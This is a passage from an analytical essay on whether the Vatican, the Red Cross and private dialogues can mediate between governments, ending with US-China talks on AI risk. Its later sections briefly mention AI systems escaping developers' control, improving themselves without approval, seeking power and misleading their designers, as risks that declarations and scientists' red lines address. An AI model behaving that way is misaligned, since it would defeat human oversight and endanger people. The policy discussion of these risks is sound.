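This literature supports hosting and message-carrying more than other mediator roles. Neither requires the go-between to know a secret or to convince either side that the other is telling the truth. If two governments cannot meet openly, a discreet host lets them talk. If they can already talk whenever they like, Fey and Ramsay's theorem suggests that a messenger without information of its own will add little.

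A weak body can also collect each side's terms in confidence and suggest a compromise, as Samoré did. This works best when both sides trust it to keep their secrets and believe it will stop mediating if they abuse the process. Having no stake in the dispute helps, because neither government wants to confide in a mediator friendly with its opponent.

Neutral experts can also help when both governments are missing the same information. Kydd suggests that an unbiased expert could tell both parties what an agreement is likely to do, because neither has anything to hide about it and the expert gains nothing by misleading them. Fey and Ramsay give the example of how much oil lies under a disputed territory. A mediator can find this out by sending geologists, but no survey can measure a leader's willingness to fight. A religious body would have to hire or borrow the technical skill this work requires.

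A go-between can vouch for a government's good faith, but this is harder. It needs a record of honest dealing with both sides, and each side must believe that the go-between would speak up if the other were planning to cheat. A body that never criticises anyone will struggle to convince them of this.

Neutral peacemakers are least suited to telling one government that the other will fight unless it gives way. In 1978, Chile sent its fleet to sea rather than rely on the Vatican to deliver that message. A government that has to send such a warning through somebody else should look for a friend of the government it wants to convince.

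## The Vatican and the Red Cross between governments, 2014 to 2026

In 2014 Pope Francis helped the United States and Cuba restore diplomatic relations, mainly by writing two letters and giving their envoys a place to meet. Research on mediation suggests that a weak and neutral body can do this. In 2016 the Holy See attempted more in Venezuela and failed. In Ukraine, both the Holy See and the ICRC have worked mostly on prisoners and children.

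### Two letters and a witness

The United States broke off relations with Cuba in 1961. In June 2013 aides to President Barack Obama began secret talks in Canada with Cuban officials, including President Raúl Castro's son Alejandro. Prisoners were a major obstacle. Cuba was holding Alan Gross, an American aid contractor, and wanted the return of three Cuban intelligence agents serving long sentences in American prisons.

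Obama discussed Cuba with Francis in March 2014. That summer the Pope wrote to Obama and Raúl Castro, urging them to resolve the prisoners' cases and begin a new phase in relations. He gave the letters to Cardinal Jaime Ortega, the archbishop of Havana, who had negotiated with Castro in 2010 over the release of political prisoners. Ortega delivered Castro's letter and then flew to Washington, where a lecture at Georgetown University gave him a public reason for the trip. He handed Obama the other letter at the White House on 18 August.

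In October both delegations went to the Vatican and told Cardinal Pietro Parolin, its Secretary of State, what their governments had agreed to do. Obama and Castro announced the deal on 17 December. Cuba freed Gross, exchanged a jailed American spy for the three agents, and agreed to release 53 political prisoners. The embassies reopened the following July.

The Holy See had acted as a kind of guarantor, but not a strong one. In its own statement, it claimed only to have offered its good offices, and it had no way to check what either government did or to punish a breach. American officials said afterwards that they had wanted an outside party both sides could rely on, not somebody to break a deadlock. A president who backed out would be breaking a promise his envoys had made in front of the Pope's most senior official. The Church's support also helped Obama defend the deal at home.

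Leaders are more likely to keep promises of this kind than their successors are. Donald Trump restored some of the restrictions on Cuba in June 2017. In January 2025 President Joe Biden moved to take Cuba off the American list of state sponsors of terrorism, and Cuba told Francis that it would free 553 prisoners. Trump reversed Biden's decision six days later, when he returned to office. Cuba paused the releases but completed them in March, perhaps partly because it had made the promise to the Pope.

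Crux, a Catholic news site, lists the thaw among the achievements people abroad praise Francis for. He deserves some of the credit, but the two governments had been talking for about a year before he wrote to them. His letters probably helped move their talks along, and the Vatican acted as a witness at the October meeting.

### Venezuela, where one side had no reason to settle

In October 2016 Venezuela's electoral authorities blocked the opposition's attempt to remove President Nicolás Maduro through a referendum. A Vatican envoy then joined former leaders of Spain, Panama and the Dominican Republic in convening talks. Opposition leaders called off a march on the presidential palace to give the talks a chance. Parolin knew the country well because he had been the Pope's ambassador there from 2009 to 2013.

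On 1 December Parolin wrote to the parties that the talks had to get the government to release political prisoners, let in food and medicine, agree to an election timetable and give the opposition-controlled parliament its powers back. The opposition stayed away from the next session, complaining that the government had done none of this. Maduro's allies accused Parolin of meddling.

In the Cuban case the Vatican only had to hear promises that the two governments had already worked out. In Venezuela it was trying to obtain promises, nearly all of them from Maduro's government, so pressing for them looked like support for the opposition. Maduro also had less reason to give way once the opposition had called off its march. Some of his opponents concluded that the talks had mainly given him time.

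In February 2017 the Holy See's ambassador, Aldo Giordano, told reporters that it would still help as an observer if both Venezuela's government and the opposition asked. This was also the Vatican's usual condition in the Beagle Channel dispute. Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Vatican's foreign minister, said the same month that the Beagle mediation showed peace was possible "if there is political will", according to Crux. Francis said that April that the Venezuelan talks had failed because the parties had not accepted the proposals or had watered them down.

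### Cardinal Zuppi's lists

In May 2023, more than a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Francis made Cardinal Matteo Zuppi his envoy. Zuppi had helped mediate in Mozambique as a young priest of Sant'Egidio. Vatican News (2024) lists his journeys in 2023. He saw President Volodymyr Zelensky in Kyiv on 5–6 June, and Vladimir Putin's foreign policy adviser, Yuri Ushakov, in Moscow on 28–30 June. He then took a letter from Francis to Biden in Washington in July, and met Li Hui, China's envoy for the war, in Beijing on 13–15 September.

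These visits made no progress towards a settlement. ANSA (2023) reported that the Kremlin described the talks with Ushakov as an exchange of views on humanitarian questions and said they had reached no specific agreement. Some of Francis's remarks about the war had also offended both Kyiv and Moscow.

The mission did set up a way to pass names. Ukraine gives the Vatican lists of its prisoners, and the Vatican passes the lists to Russia's ambassador to the Holy See, who sends them to Moscow, according to The Pillar's *Why did Cardinal Zuppi return to Ukraine?*. Lists presumably travel the other way too. The Pope has a nuncio, or ambassador, in both Kyiv and Moscow. Gallagher said in 2024 that direct contact between the parties helped, especially when the two nuncios were present. By then the Holy See had forwarded thousands of names, Vatican News (2024) reported.

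It is harder to say how many people came home because of the lists. In June 2024 Russia freed a group of prisoners that included two priests, and Zelensky thanked the Holy See for its efforts. But Ukraine had by then recovered 3,310 prisoners since the invasion, and the United Arab Emirates had mediated an exchange of 180 prisoners that week (Vatican News, 2024). Russia's foreign ministry later credited Zuppi with the return of 16 wounded soldiers in two exchanges. According to Catholic News Agency, the Emirates brokered those exchanges, which involved nearly 400 people. The Vatican seems to have been most useful in adding particular people, such as priests and wounded men, to exchanges that a richer state had arranged.

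The figures for children are even less certain. Ukraine has recorded 19,546 children whom Russia deported or forcibly transferred, and its human rights ombudsman counted 1,247 returned through all channels by March 2025. *Zelenskyy asks Vatican to formalize mediation role for return of Ukrainians* (Winfield, 2025) reported that November that it was unclear whether the Vatican's channel had returned anybody. The Pillar cites *Avvenire*, the Italian bishops' newspaper, which reported by July 2026 that Zuppi's arrangement had helped more than 1,500 minors leave Russia, more than the total for all channels sixteen months earlier. *Avvenire* may be counting every child whose case went through the channel, including those whom other governments were also trying to bring home.

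Iryna Vereshchuk, a senior aide to Zelensky, explained to reporters why the informal channel often failed. Russia wants its captured soldiers back, so both sides have something to trade. But Ukraine holds no Russian civilians, so Moscow gains nothing by answering a list of Ukrainian ones, and the informal arrangement let it leave the list unanswered. Zelensky therefore asked Pope Leo XIV, who had succeeded Francis in May 2025, to make the arrangement formal. Vereshchuk expected Russia would then have to respond. This seems optimistic, since a formal procedure would make Russia's silence more obvious but would not give it a reason to release anyone.

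### An offer that Moscow did not want

Soon after his election, Leo said the Holy See was ready to help enemies meet face to face. Trump and other leaders discussed the Vatican as a venue for talks between Russia and Ukraine. Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, dismissed the idea, saying it would be inelegant for two Orthodox countries to discuss their differences on Catholic ground. The delegations met in Istanbul instead.

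By July 2025 Leo was playing down the prospect of Vatican mediation. Ukrinform's *Pope acknowledges Vatican mediation to end Russian war unrealistic* reports an interview in which he distinguished between speaking up for peace and acting as a mediator, which he called "not as realistic". He thought other actors would have to push the warring governments hard enough to make them look for another way. The Holy See lacked the leverage to do this itself. That December Leo suggested Italy could act as an intermediary, and he criticised an American peace plan for initially leaving out Europe (Euromaidan Press' *Pope Leo XIV calls for European role in Ukraine peace*).

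Religion Watch's *Vatican seeking new diplomatic role under Leo XIV* summarises a broader argument by the theologian Massimo Faggioli that governments may accept peacemaking by Catholic groups such as Sant'Egidio, but do not accept the Holy See itself as a real mediator between countries at war, especially when religion is part of the quarrel. Lavrov's reply fits this view well. The Beagle Channel dispute, between two Catholic countries, was the opposite case.

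Leo's foreign minister, Gallagher, visited Ukraine in July 2026 and met Lavrov in Moscow on 25 August. This was the first in-person meeting between the two countries' foreign ministers in five years. Papachristou and McElwee (2026), in *Vatican foreign minister, in Moscow, says Ukraine war must end*, describe it as the first in-person talks between Vatican and Russian officials in that time, but Zuppi had met Lavrov and Ushakov in Moscow in October 2024 (Holy See Press Office, 2024). Gallagher and Lavrov agreed to cooperate on humanitarian matters, including help for children. Asia Times (2026) reported that Lavrov praised the Holy See's balance and offered to resume regular consultations between deputy ministers, and that the two also discussed military uses of AI.

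Gallagher said that the details of a settlement were for the warring parties to decide, that neither seemed to want the Holy See directly involved in negotiations, and that its resources were "modest", according to The Catholic Herald's *Archbishop Gallagher reflects on 'difficult dialogue' with Lavrov*. He defended the visit by arguing that isolating countries does not help. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, landed in Moscow while Gallagher was speaking to the press. Instead of going through the Vatican, Washington had reportedly sent him to warn Russia about its support for Iran and its activities in Europe.

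The Vatican can still raise humanitarian requests at the highest level. Pope Leo telephoned Putin on 16 October 2026 and Zelensky three days later, asking both for a local ceasefire at Oleshky, a town in southern Ukraine where 2,000 people were trapped without food (O'Connell, *Pope Leo spoke by phone with President Zelensky about reaching a ceasefire*, 2026). On 20 October it was still unclear whether the two presidents would act on the request (The Catholic Herald, *After Putin, Pope calls Zelensky to discuss 'humanitarian ceasefire'*, 2026).

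### Where the Red Cross can and cannot go

The ICRC usually enters an exchange after others have negotiated it. In October 2025 its staff collected the last 20 living Israeli hostages from Hamas in Gaza under a deal that the United States, Qatar, Egypt and Turkey had brokered. Sometimes it also helps with the negotiation. In March 2023 it and the United Nations co-chaired talks at which Yemen's warring parties agreed to free almost 900 detainees, and the next month it flew them home between cities on opposite sides of the front. It could guarantee each side that the aircraft carried only the people on the list, which was enough for an exchange in which both sides released prisoners at the same time.

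Visiting people who are still in captivity is much harder. The Third Geneva Convention entitles ICRC delegates to go wherever a state holds prisoners of war. Russia has ratified the convention, but The Pillar reports that it has let delegates into only some camps and that many remain closed. In July 2022 an explosion killed more than 50 Ukrainian prisoners at Olenivka, in Russian-held territory. The ICRC asked to see the site and the survivors but did not get access. Hamas never let the ICRC visit the hostages, and Israel stopped ICRC visits to Palestinian detainees after the attack of 7 October 2023.

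The ICRC has had more success passing on information. It collects the names of captured people from each side and tells their families. A government can hand over a name without letting anyone see how it treats the person. Vereshchuk said that Ukraine had identified about 2,000 civilians in Russian captivity through the Red Cross.

In 2026 Zuppi himself got into a Russian camp, after first visiting a Ukrainian one. In July he spent nearly three hours at Zakhid-1, a Ukrainian prison for captured Russian soldiers, where 9colonne reports that he gave the inmates keyrings for the house keys he hoped they would soon be using. Kyiv wanted Rome's help getting access to Russia's camps, where systematic torture had been reported, and The Pillar guessed that the visit might encourage Moscow to reciprocate. Moscow did reciprocate, and on a three-day trip there that ended on 30 September, Zuppi visited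 Ukrainian prisoners and spoke to some of them, according to InfoVaticana's *Zuppi concluye su misión en Rusia y pide acelerar la reunificación* (2026).

Russia may have found a cardinal easier to admit than the ICRC, which asks for repeated visits and private interviews. Zuppi said he had learned about the prisoners' conditions and hoped the visit would encourage more exchanges, but he did not publicly accuse Russia of anything. Kyiv could learn little about other camps from his visit to one.

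### Beijing's price for recognition

China has long demanded that the Holy See stop recognising Taipei before the two can establish relations. It also demands that the Holy See not interfere in China's internal affairs in the name of religion. Without relations, the Vatican has no nuncio (ambassador) in Beijing who could take an urgent message to the foreign ministry.

The Vatican and China signed a provisional agreement on the appointment of Catholic bishops in China in September 2018, after decades in which the state had often installed bishops without the Pope's approval. They have never published the text. They renewed it for two years in 2020 and again in 2022, then for four years in October 2024. Critics say Beijing has broken it at least twice by naming bishops without papal consent. In April 2023 the authorities moved a bishop to Shanghai without the Vatican's consent, and Pope Francis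 approved the transfer three months later.

That September Zuppi went to Beijing and discussed with Li Hui how to restart Ukrainian grain exports. Crux's *Vatican and China discuss resumption of grain exports from Russia and Ukraine* calls this the first meeting in Beijing between a Vatican envoy and a representative of the Chinese government. That can't be right, since Vatican and Chinese officials signed the 2018 agreement there, but it was a rare public meeting on something other than Church affairs. A Chinese spokesperson welcomed Zuppi's mission. Hosting him carried little risk for Beijing, because China was not a party to the war and the visit did not imply diplomatic recognition. Talking to a papal envoy also supported China's claim to be promoting peace.

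Parolin insists that the Holy See's interests in China are "ecclesial", meaning that they concern the Church and not politics. But the Holy See still has a stake in good relations with Beijing. It needs Beijing's cooperation every time a Chinese diocese needs a bishop, and it has already tolerated at least one breach of their agreement to preserve it. An American official who received a reassuring message about China through Rome could reasonably wonder whether the Vatican would have passed on a worrying one.

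### An American pope and an American president

In 2020 Mike Pompeo, then Trump's Secretary of State, warned that the Vatican was risking its moral authority through its agreement with China. After Trump's second election victory, Parolin said that the agreement would continue "regardless of reactions that may come from America" (The Catholic Herald's *Trump can't dictate China policy to the Pope, says Vatican's top diplomat*). Leo has said that he will follow Francis's basic approach to China (USCCB's *In interview, pope talks about abuse crisis, Trump, following Pope Francis*).

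Leo, who was born in Chicago, is the first pope from the United States. This could have made Beijing suspicious of him, but he has not acted on Washington's behalf. In December 2025 he said that the administration's new security strategy would "make a huge change" in the alliance with Europe, Religion News Service reported. By March 2026 he and the administration were at odds over the American war with Iran. Leo also planned to spend the Fourth of July, the 250th anniversary of American independence, on Lampedusa, an Italian island where many migrants land. A Vatican official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was "just plain wrong" to read an anti-American message into the trip. Trump later attacked Leo publicly.

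Secretary of State Marco Rubio came to Rome in early May to repair relations with the Vatican, which afterwards announced a "shared commitment to cultivating good bilateral relations". Appia Institute's *Rubio and the Pope-ular* (2026) points out that in other times nobody would have needed to say so. Its author, Francesco Sisci, an Italian commentator with long experience of China, thinks the two sides had been unable to communicate properly for months. He argues that the Holy See can be useful to Washington only if it stays neutral and keeps its relations with every state.

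Leo's independence from Washington probably makes him more acceptable to Beijing, but each public quarrel with Trump makes him less welcome in the White House. The United States has tens of millions of Catholics, which gives him some of the influence there that John Paul II had in Argentina and Chile, and Sisci thinks Trump's attacks have made him more popular. He has no comparable influence in China, where Catholics are a small minority and the state supervises their churches, so he can embarrass only the American government.

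Washington and Beijing might let a papal envoy carry a letter or sit in on a meeting, since each has received Zuppi. Neither has asked the Holy See to do this in a dispute between them. Any permanent role would raise the issue of Taiwan, because Beijing would be giving official standing to a government that recognises Taipei, and it could ask the Vatican to switch recognition in return. Washington would probably see that switch as a Chinese victory. The two governments also had less need of a go-between than Obama and Castro did, as Trump was due in Beijing to meet President Xi Jinping the week after Rubio's visit to Rome.

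## Churches, humanitarian groups and private dialogues on AI

Pope Leo XIV has made AI a central theme of his papacy, and several people have proposed him as a go-between on AI for Washington and Beijing. So far the Vatican has mostly written, campaigned and lent its buildings to others. Private organisations have been bringing American and Chinese AI experts together for several years, with far less publicity.

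### From a voluntary pledge to a call for a slowdown

In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body concerned with bioethics, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Microsoft, IBM, the Italian government and the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization signed it, promising that AI systems would be transparent, impartial and secure, and that somebody would always be responsible for what the systems did. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in 2023, and representatives of several Asian religions signed at Hiroshima in 2024. The pledge is voluntary and nobody inspects the signatories.

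Pope Francis asked governments to adopt a binding treaty on AI in his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024, and that June he urged the G7 leaders to ban lethal autonomous weapons. *Antiqua et Nova* ("Old and New"), a note issued by two Vatican departments in January 2025, is mostly about how human intelligence differs from artificial intelligence, but it also repeats his objection to such weapons and warns of a destabilising arms race.

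Leo went further in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"). *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (Holy See Press Office, 2026) gives the signing date as 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. Some of his requests are for ordinary legislation. *The Vatican is turning its AI campaign into permanent machinery this week* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wants lawmakers to set age limits for children and hold the platforms themselves accountable. He also wants data treated as a common good and not left wholly in private hands.

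Pope Leo's larger request is that governments act together. ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the encyclical as a call for robust regulation and a slowdown. Of these requests, only a slowdown might need a go-between, because a government that slows down alone risks being overtaken. Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, raised this worry in May 2025 by asking whether China would pause if the United States did.

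### Castel Gandolfo, AI4Peace and the December summit

Seven weeks after Leo published the encyclical, more than 200 people met at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence, for an assembly on AI and nuclear war. The Vatican hosted it, but Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) credits the idea to International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) and an assembly of Nobel laureates. Pugwash, whose scientists had discussed sealed detection stations in 1962, was a partner. According to Catholic Culture's *Nobel laureates, Catholic prelates adopt Rome Declaration*, so was the Domus Communis Foundation, headed by Cardinal Silvano Tomasi, a retired Vatican diplomat.

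*Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) lists Nobel winners in peace, medicine, economics and physics among the meeting's attendees, along with nuclear weapons researchers, religious leaders of several faiths, and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) gives the meeting's purposes as addressing the risks and building public awareness and momentum, which are the purposes of a campaign.

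On 16 July the laureates signed the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), which they called the Rome Declaration, at Rome's city hall. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that control and launch nuclear weapons. It also calls on governments not to permit fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without human involvement, unless people can monitor and halt the process. Finally, it asks governments, companies and international organisations to create shared mechanisms, such as verification, that would make a coordinated slowdown possible. It doesn't propose who would do the verifying, and any nuclear power could sign a treaty against "reckless" integration and maintain that its own integration was careful.

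The assembly came closest to diplomacy in a closed-door working group, whose subjects included the prospect of dialogues between the United States, Russia and China, according to ANU's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly*. At least one Chinese scholar, the nuclear policy expert Tong Zhao, spoke on a panel, according to APLN, a network of security specialists in Asia and the Pacific. But Zhao works for an American think tank, and neither Pugwash nor Clarke mentions a delegation from Washington or Beijing.

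In *Beyond the Rome Declaration*, Nikita Gryazin, a fellow at the European Leadership Network, writes that the declaration has created political momentum, but that its significance will depend on whether governments, international organisations and companies turn its principles into safeguards. He wants measures that restore time for nuclear decisions, because shorter warning times leave less room for consultation. They also leave less room for mediation. Cardinal Samoré had almost two weeks to get the Argentine and Chilean governments to agree on a procedure, and a crisis sped up by AI systems might not last that long.

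A symposium called AI4Peace opened at the Pontifical Lateran University in Rome on 21 September, under the Italian office of the United Nations' University for Peace, the Lateran and the Pontifical Academy for Life. Stanciuc reports that it was due to end the next day with the founding of a permanent organisation, the AI4Peace International Association. The academy's chancellor, Andrea Ciucci, read out a short message from Leo. The speakers included the economist Jeffrey Sachs, a persistent critic of American policy towards China.

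On 2 December Leo received participants in a summit of Nobel peace laureates in Rome on nuclear weapons, the climate and AI. Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates* quotes his wish that AI "may become an instrument of peace". The day before, Joseph Gerson of the International Peace Bureau, a Nobel peace laureate itself, warned that nuclear powers were increasing the danger of miscalculation by building AI into their military operations.

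Throughout these efforts, the Vatican either argued for a position or gave others a place to argue for it. The United States and China did not ask anyone to mediate between them at any of these events. Catholic Culture's *Holy See is open to dialogue on AI, papal message emphasizes* reports that Pope Leo told a United Nations summit in July that the Holy See was ready for dialogue on AI. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the Holy See or any other religious body has carried a message about AI between Washington and Beijing. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a successful channel would be secret. For example, Cardinal Ortega delivered Pope Francis's letter to Obama four months before the public heard of it.

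### The case for asking the Pope

The most detailed proposal is Joanna Wiaterek's *Could the Vatican mediate US-China AI peace?* She starts from the problem that neither government knows how far the other has got, so either might misjudge the other's progress and act first. She thinks a third party with no military or economic ambitions could make room for a conversation that the two governments cannot start on their own. The Holy See isn't trying to build advanced AI, and it has decades of experience in bringing people together to discuss nuclear weapons.

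In the least ambitious of her three scenarios, the Pontifical Academy of Sciences invites leading American and Chinese scientists to a study week on the risks of advanced AI, and they write a joint report on what each side fears. The academy, which is separate from the Pontifical Academy for Life, appoints scientists of any religion or none. Its members include Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Wiaterek admits that a single meeting might be little more than symbolic and would not create a lasting channel for communication.

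The next scenario deals with that by making the meeting regular, perhaps every six months, so that researchers and technical advisers could compare forecasts and safety concerns. Scientists would have to keep coming when relations were bad, and she isn't sure that what they learned would reach security officials or the AI companies. In the boldest scenario, Leo receives American and Chinese officials to negotiate a binding agreement. She cites the Beagle Channel treaty and the Cuban thaw as precedents. But she says the talks might look idealistic without the earlier steps, the companies make many of the key decisions, and the Vatican could not enforce anything.

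The middle scenario looks the most promising. The Vatican would need to provide only a meeting place and some patience, which the evidence on weak mediators supports most strongly. The precedents for the boldest scenario are less helpful than they look, because Argentina and Chile had both asked the Pope to mediate, and Washington and Havana were already talking when Francis wrote to them.

Brian Green directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center and has advised the Vatican on AI. In National Catholic Register's *Can Pope Leo Help Stop the ‘AI Arms Race’?*, he says that no religion other than Catholicism is big enough or has a central authority, so "there's just nowhere else to turn to". He and others also argue that the Holy See, unlike a national government, has no investments or worldly interests at stake in AI. Will Jones, who leads work with religions at the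 Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI disasters, adds that the Church has fostered cooperation on difficult technologies before, citing nuclear proliferation and human cloning.

The Holy See has no AI industry to protect, which is rare among bodies that governments take seriously, but it does have a stake in the outcome because Leo has called for a slowdown. If he told Washington that Beijing would honour one, American officials would have to ask whether he would say so whether or not it was true. Kydd found the same difficulty with mediators who only want peace. Chinese officials might notice that the Vatican's partners in the industry are mostly American, from Microsoft and IBM in 2020 to Anthropic, whose co-founder Christopher Olah helped Leo present the encyclical. Jones's examples are cases of the Church arguing against something, which takes no special trust from either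 side.

### The Academy's delegations of 1981

The Pontifical Academy of Sciences once went directly to hostile governments. In October 1981 fourteen scientists met at its headquarters in the Vatican to examine how nuclear weapons would affect human health. They included Victor Weisskopf, an American physicist who had worked on the first atomic bomb, and the Soviet geneticist Nikolai Bochkov. They concluded that doctors could do almost nothing for the survivors of a nuclear war, and that anybody who talked of winning one did not understand this.

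That December John Paul II sent delegations of scientists to present the findings to Ronald Reagan, Leonid Brezhnev, Margaret Thatcher, François Mitterrand and the president of the United Nations General Assembly. Weisskopf was in the group that saw Reagan, and the French geneticist Jérôme Lejeune went to Moscow. The Polish government imposed martial law the same week, with Soviet encouragement, but the Pope, himself Polish, did not call off the delegations.

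Each leader got the same document, and the scientists carried no message from one government to another. The document dealt with a question on which neither side had anything to hide, since burns and radiation would kill Russians and Americans alike. Kydd thinks neutral experts can help with this kind of question. It also helped that people from both blocs had written the report, so neither leader could easily call it the other side's propaganda.

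It is hard to say how much this changed. In April 1982 Reagan said in a radio address that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", which is close to what the scientists had told him. But by then America and Europe had a large movement against nuclear weapons, and physicians had been making the same argument in public for some time. The Academy kept holding meetings on nuclear war, and Wiaterek notes that it gave scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain a place to exchange ideas throughout the 1980s.

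A similar joint report on AI would be harder to write. Doctors in 1981 had evidence from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they broadly agreed about burns and radiation. AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and each side wants to keep some of the facts that would settle the matter from the other, such as how capable an unreleased model is. The report could still cover failures that endanger both countries, such as a system escaping its developers' control.

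### Whether either government would listen

Paolo Carozza, an expert in international law at Notre Dame and a co-chairman of Meta's Oversight Board, told the National Catholic Register that the chances of meaningful international agreements on AI looked "very poor". His doubt is about the governments, so it would apply to any mediator. Victor Gaetan, who writes on Vatican diplomacy, doubts that Pope Leo wants to mediate. He thinks the Pope aims to teach the people who lead AI and shift the conversation. Gaetan saw no evidence that either power was interested in negotiating restraint, and could hardly imagine what would make them do so "short of a disaster".

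In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to explore a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security. This partly answers Gaetan, because it shows that the two governments were willing to negotiate something. But the mechanism would not limit AI development, and they reached the agreement without the Vatican.

Green himself objects that the Pope can get a hearing in Washington but not in Beijing, because "China is absolutely not willing", and that without China there can be no cooperation. This is a slight overstatement, as Cardinal Zuppi's visit to Beijing showed. In 2017 Huang Jiefu, a former deputy health minister who ran China's organ transplant reforms, also attended a summit on organ trafficking at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, which critics thought gave China respectability it hadn't earned. Beijing seems able to tolerate the Vatican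 on subjects where doing so brings China some respectability. AI is different because Chinese leaders treat it as a matter of national strength, and the Vatican has little to offer them there.

Washington's willingness to listen also has limits. Brian Burch, the American ambassador to the Holy See, said in May 2026 that the United States welcomed the Vatican's contribution to the debate on AI regulation. National Catholic Register's *US ‘Welcomes’ Vatican Input on AI Regulation, Says Ambassador Burch* reports that he would not say whether Washington would sign an agreement brokered by the Vatican, because the answer was "in the details". He described the Holy See's comments on AI as largely pastoral and concerned with broad principles. Vance has likewise called the encyclical profound and said that the Church is better equipped than the American government to provide moral leadership on AI.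 Both men welcomed the Pope's moral guidance, but that does not mean they would want him involved in negotiations.

### A pope who contradicts a president

On 28 September 2026, flying home from France, Pope Leo took a question about what the United States and China in particular should do to prevent catastrophic risks from AI. Trump had called fears of AI going rogue a "hoax". Leo said that the experts' concerns were not "fake news" and that governments could not "just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen", ABC News reports. He added that he was not in panic mode and slept at night. He had contradicted Trump on the subject he would be carrying messages about as a mediator, a few days after Trump had met Xi in Washington. At that meeting Xi had stressed keeping AI under human control while Trump dismissed calls for regulation, so the Pope's public position was closer to what Xi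 had said than to what Trump had said.

A go-between can keep the role after disagreeing publicly with the parties, as Samoré did, but he criticized both sides. Norman Cousins had to persuade Moscow, and his opinions on nuclear tests were welcome there.

How much Leo's views on AI would weaken him as a messenger depends on the message. They would hardly matter if he were carrying a sealed letter from Beijing to the White House, provided that Trump would receive his envoy. They would matter more if Beijing wanted to convince Washington that a Chinese AI system had escaped control and might spread. Trump would then be hearing the claim from a rival with reasons to exaggerate, through a pope who already thinks such things can happen. By Kydd's reasoning, a well-known sceptic of AI risk, or an American company that stood to lose money from the news, would make a better messenger.

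The Vatican kept quiet about the Ukrainian Catholics in the 1960s to protect a possible role as a mediator. Leo could have done the same on AI, but neither Washington nor Beijing had asked for his help, and he would have lost most of his influence on the subject, which comes from speaking about it.

### What the Red Cross asks of military AI

The ICRC has limited its work on AI to the technology's use in war. In 2021 it recommended that states adopt new binding rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The rules would ban weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and weapons designed to attack people. States could use other kinds only with human supervision and limits on targets, places and duration. In October 2023 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, joined the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, in asking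 governments to conclude a treaty on these weapons by 2026. The ICRC also insists that when commanders use AI to help choose targets, people must still make the judgments that the laws of war require.

The United States has long resisted a binding treaty of this kind, so the ICRC, like Leo, disagrees in public with one of the two powers. It does so more safely than he does, because its positions concern the law that should apply to every army, and it presents them to all governments in the same terms without commenting on what a president has said. Its expertise is in what weapons do to people and how armies behave, which would be useful if an AI-controlled weapon killed civilians, but much less so if a laboratory lost control of a model.

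### Americans and Chinese in Geneva, Beijing and Venice

American and Chinese specialists have been meeting without a church's involvement. One host is the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a private mediation organisation in Geneva that was founded in 1999 and originally named after Henry Dunant, a founder of the Red Cross. Governments provide most of its funding. Over about two years it consulted American, Chinese and other experts on military uses of AI, and in 2021 it published a draft code of conduct for AI-enabled military systems. The draft has no official standing, but it gave participants an agreed text to take home, as track two talks normally do.

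The Shaikh Group, another private mediator, has worked mainly on conflicts in the Middle East. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that it had held two confidential meetings in Geneva, in July and October 2023. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions. The big Chinese technology companies did not take part. It is not clear who paid for the meetings. The participants discussed risks, safety research and possible technical cooperation. Attendees said that some proposals fed into international discussions that year, including the British government's AI summit in November, and that officials in Washington, London and Beijing knew about the talks.

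Both sides therefore sent people with a stake in the subject. Track two talks can work that way, but a government may mistake a private opinion for an official offer, as with Pugwash in 1962. An Anthropic employee cannot speak for the White House, and a Tsinghua professor may be closer to the Chinese government than any of the Americans are to theirs.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are more open. Senior scientists started them in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house, and the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit organisation, now runs them. Leading figures have included Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell, who teaches in California, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. Research institutes and charities have organised the meetings, and some hosts have official connections. The Chinese government, for example, supports the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which hosted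 the second meeting in March 2024.

In Beijing the scientists agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, take steps to gain undue power, or substantially help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out very damaging cyberattacks. They also agreed that no system should be able to keep misleading its designers about whether it might do any of these things. Some participants met senior Chinese officials afterwards. In Venice that September the scientists asked states to set up bodies that would register advanced models, report incidents and agree in advance on emergency plans. They also asked for funding for independent research on verification.

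Wiaterek cites these dialogues as a parallel to the regular forum she proposes. Scientists already have these places to meet, and the organisers understand the subject, so it is not obvious what the Vatican would add. The Pontifical Academy would be more useful if relations got so bad that scientists could no longer travel to each other's countries, or if a charity's funding made either government suspicious. It is permanent and has hosted such meetings before, although Chinese institutions would still need permission to send people to a state that recognises Taipei.

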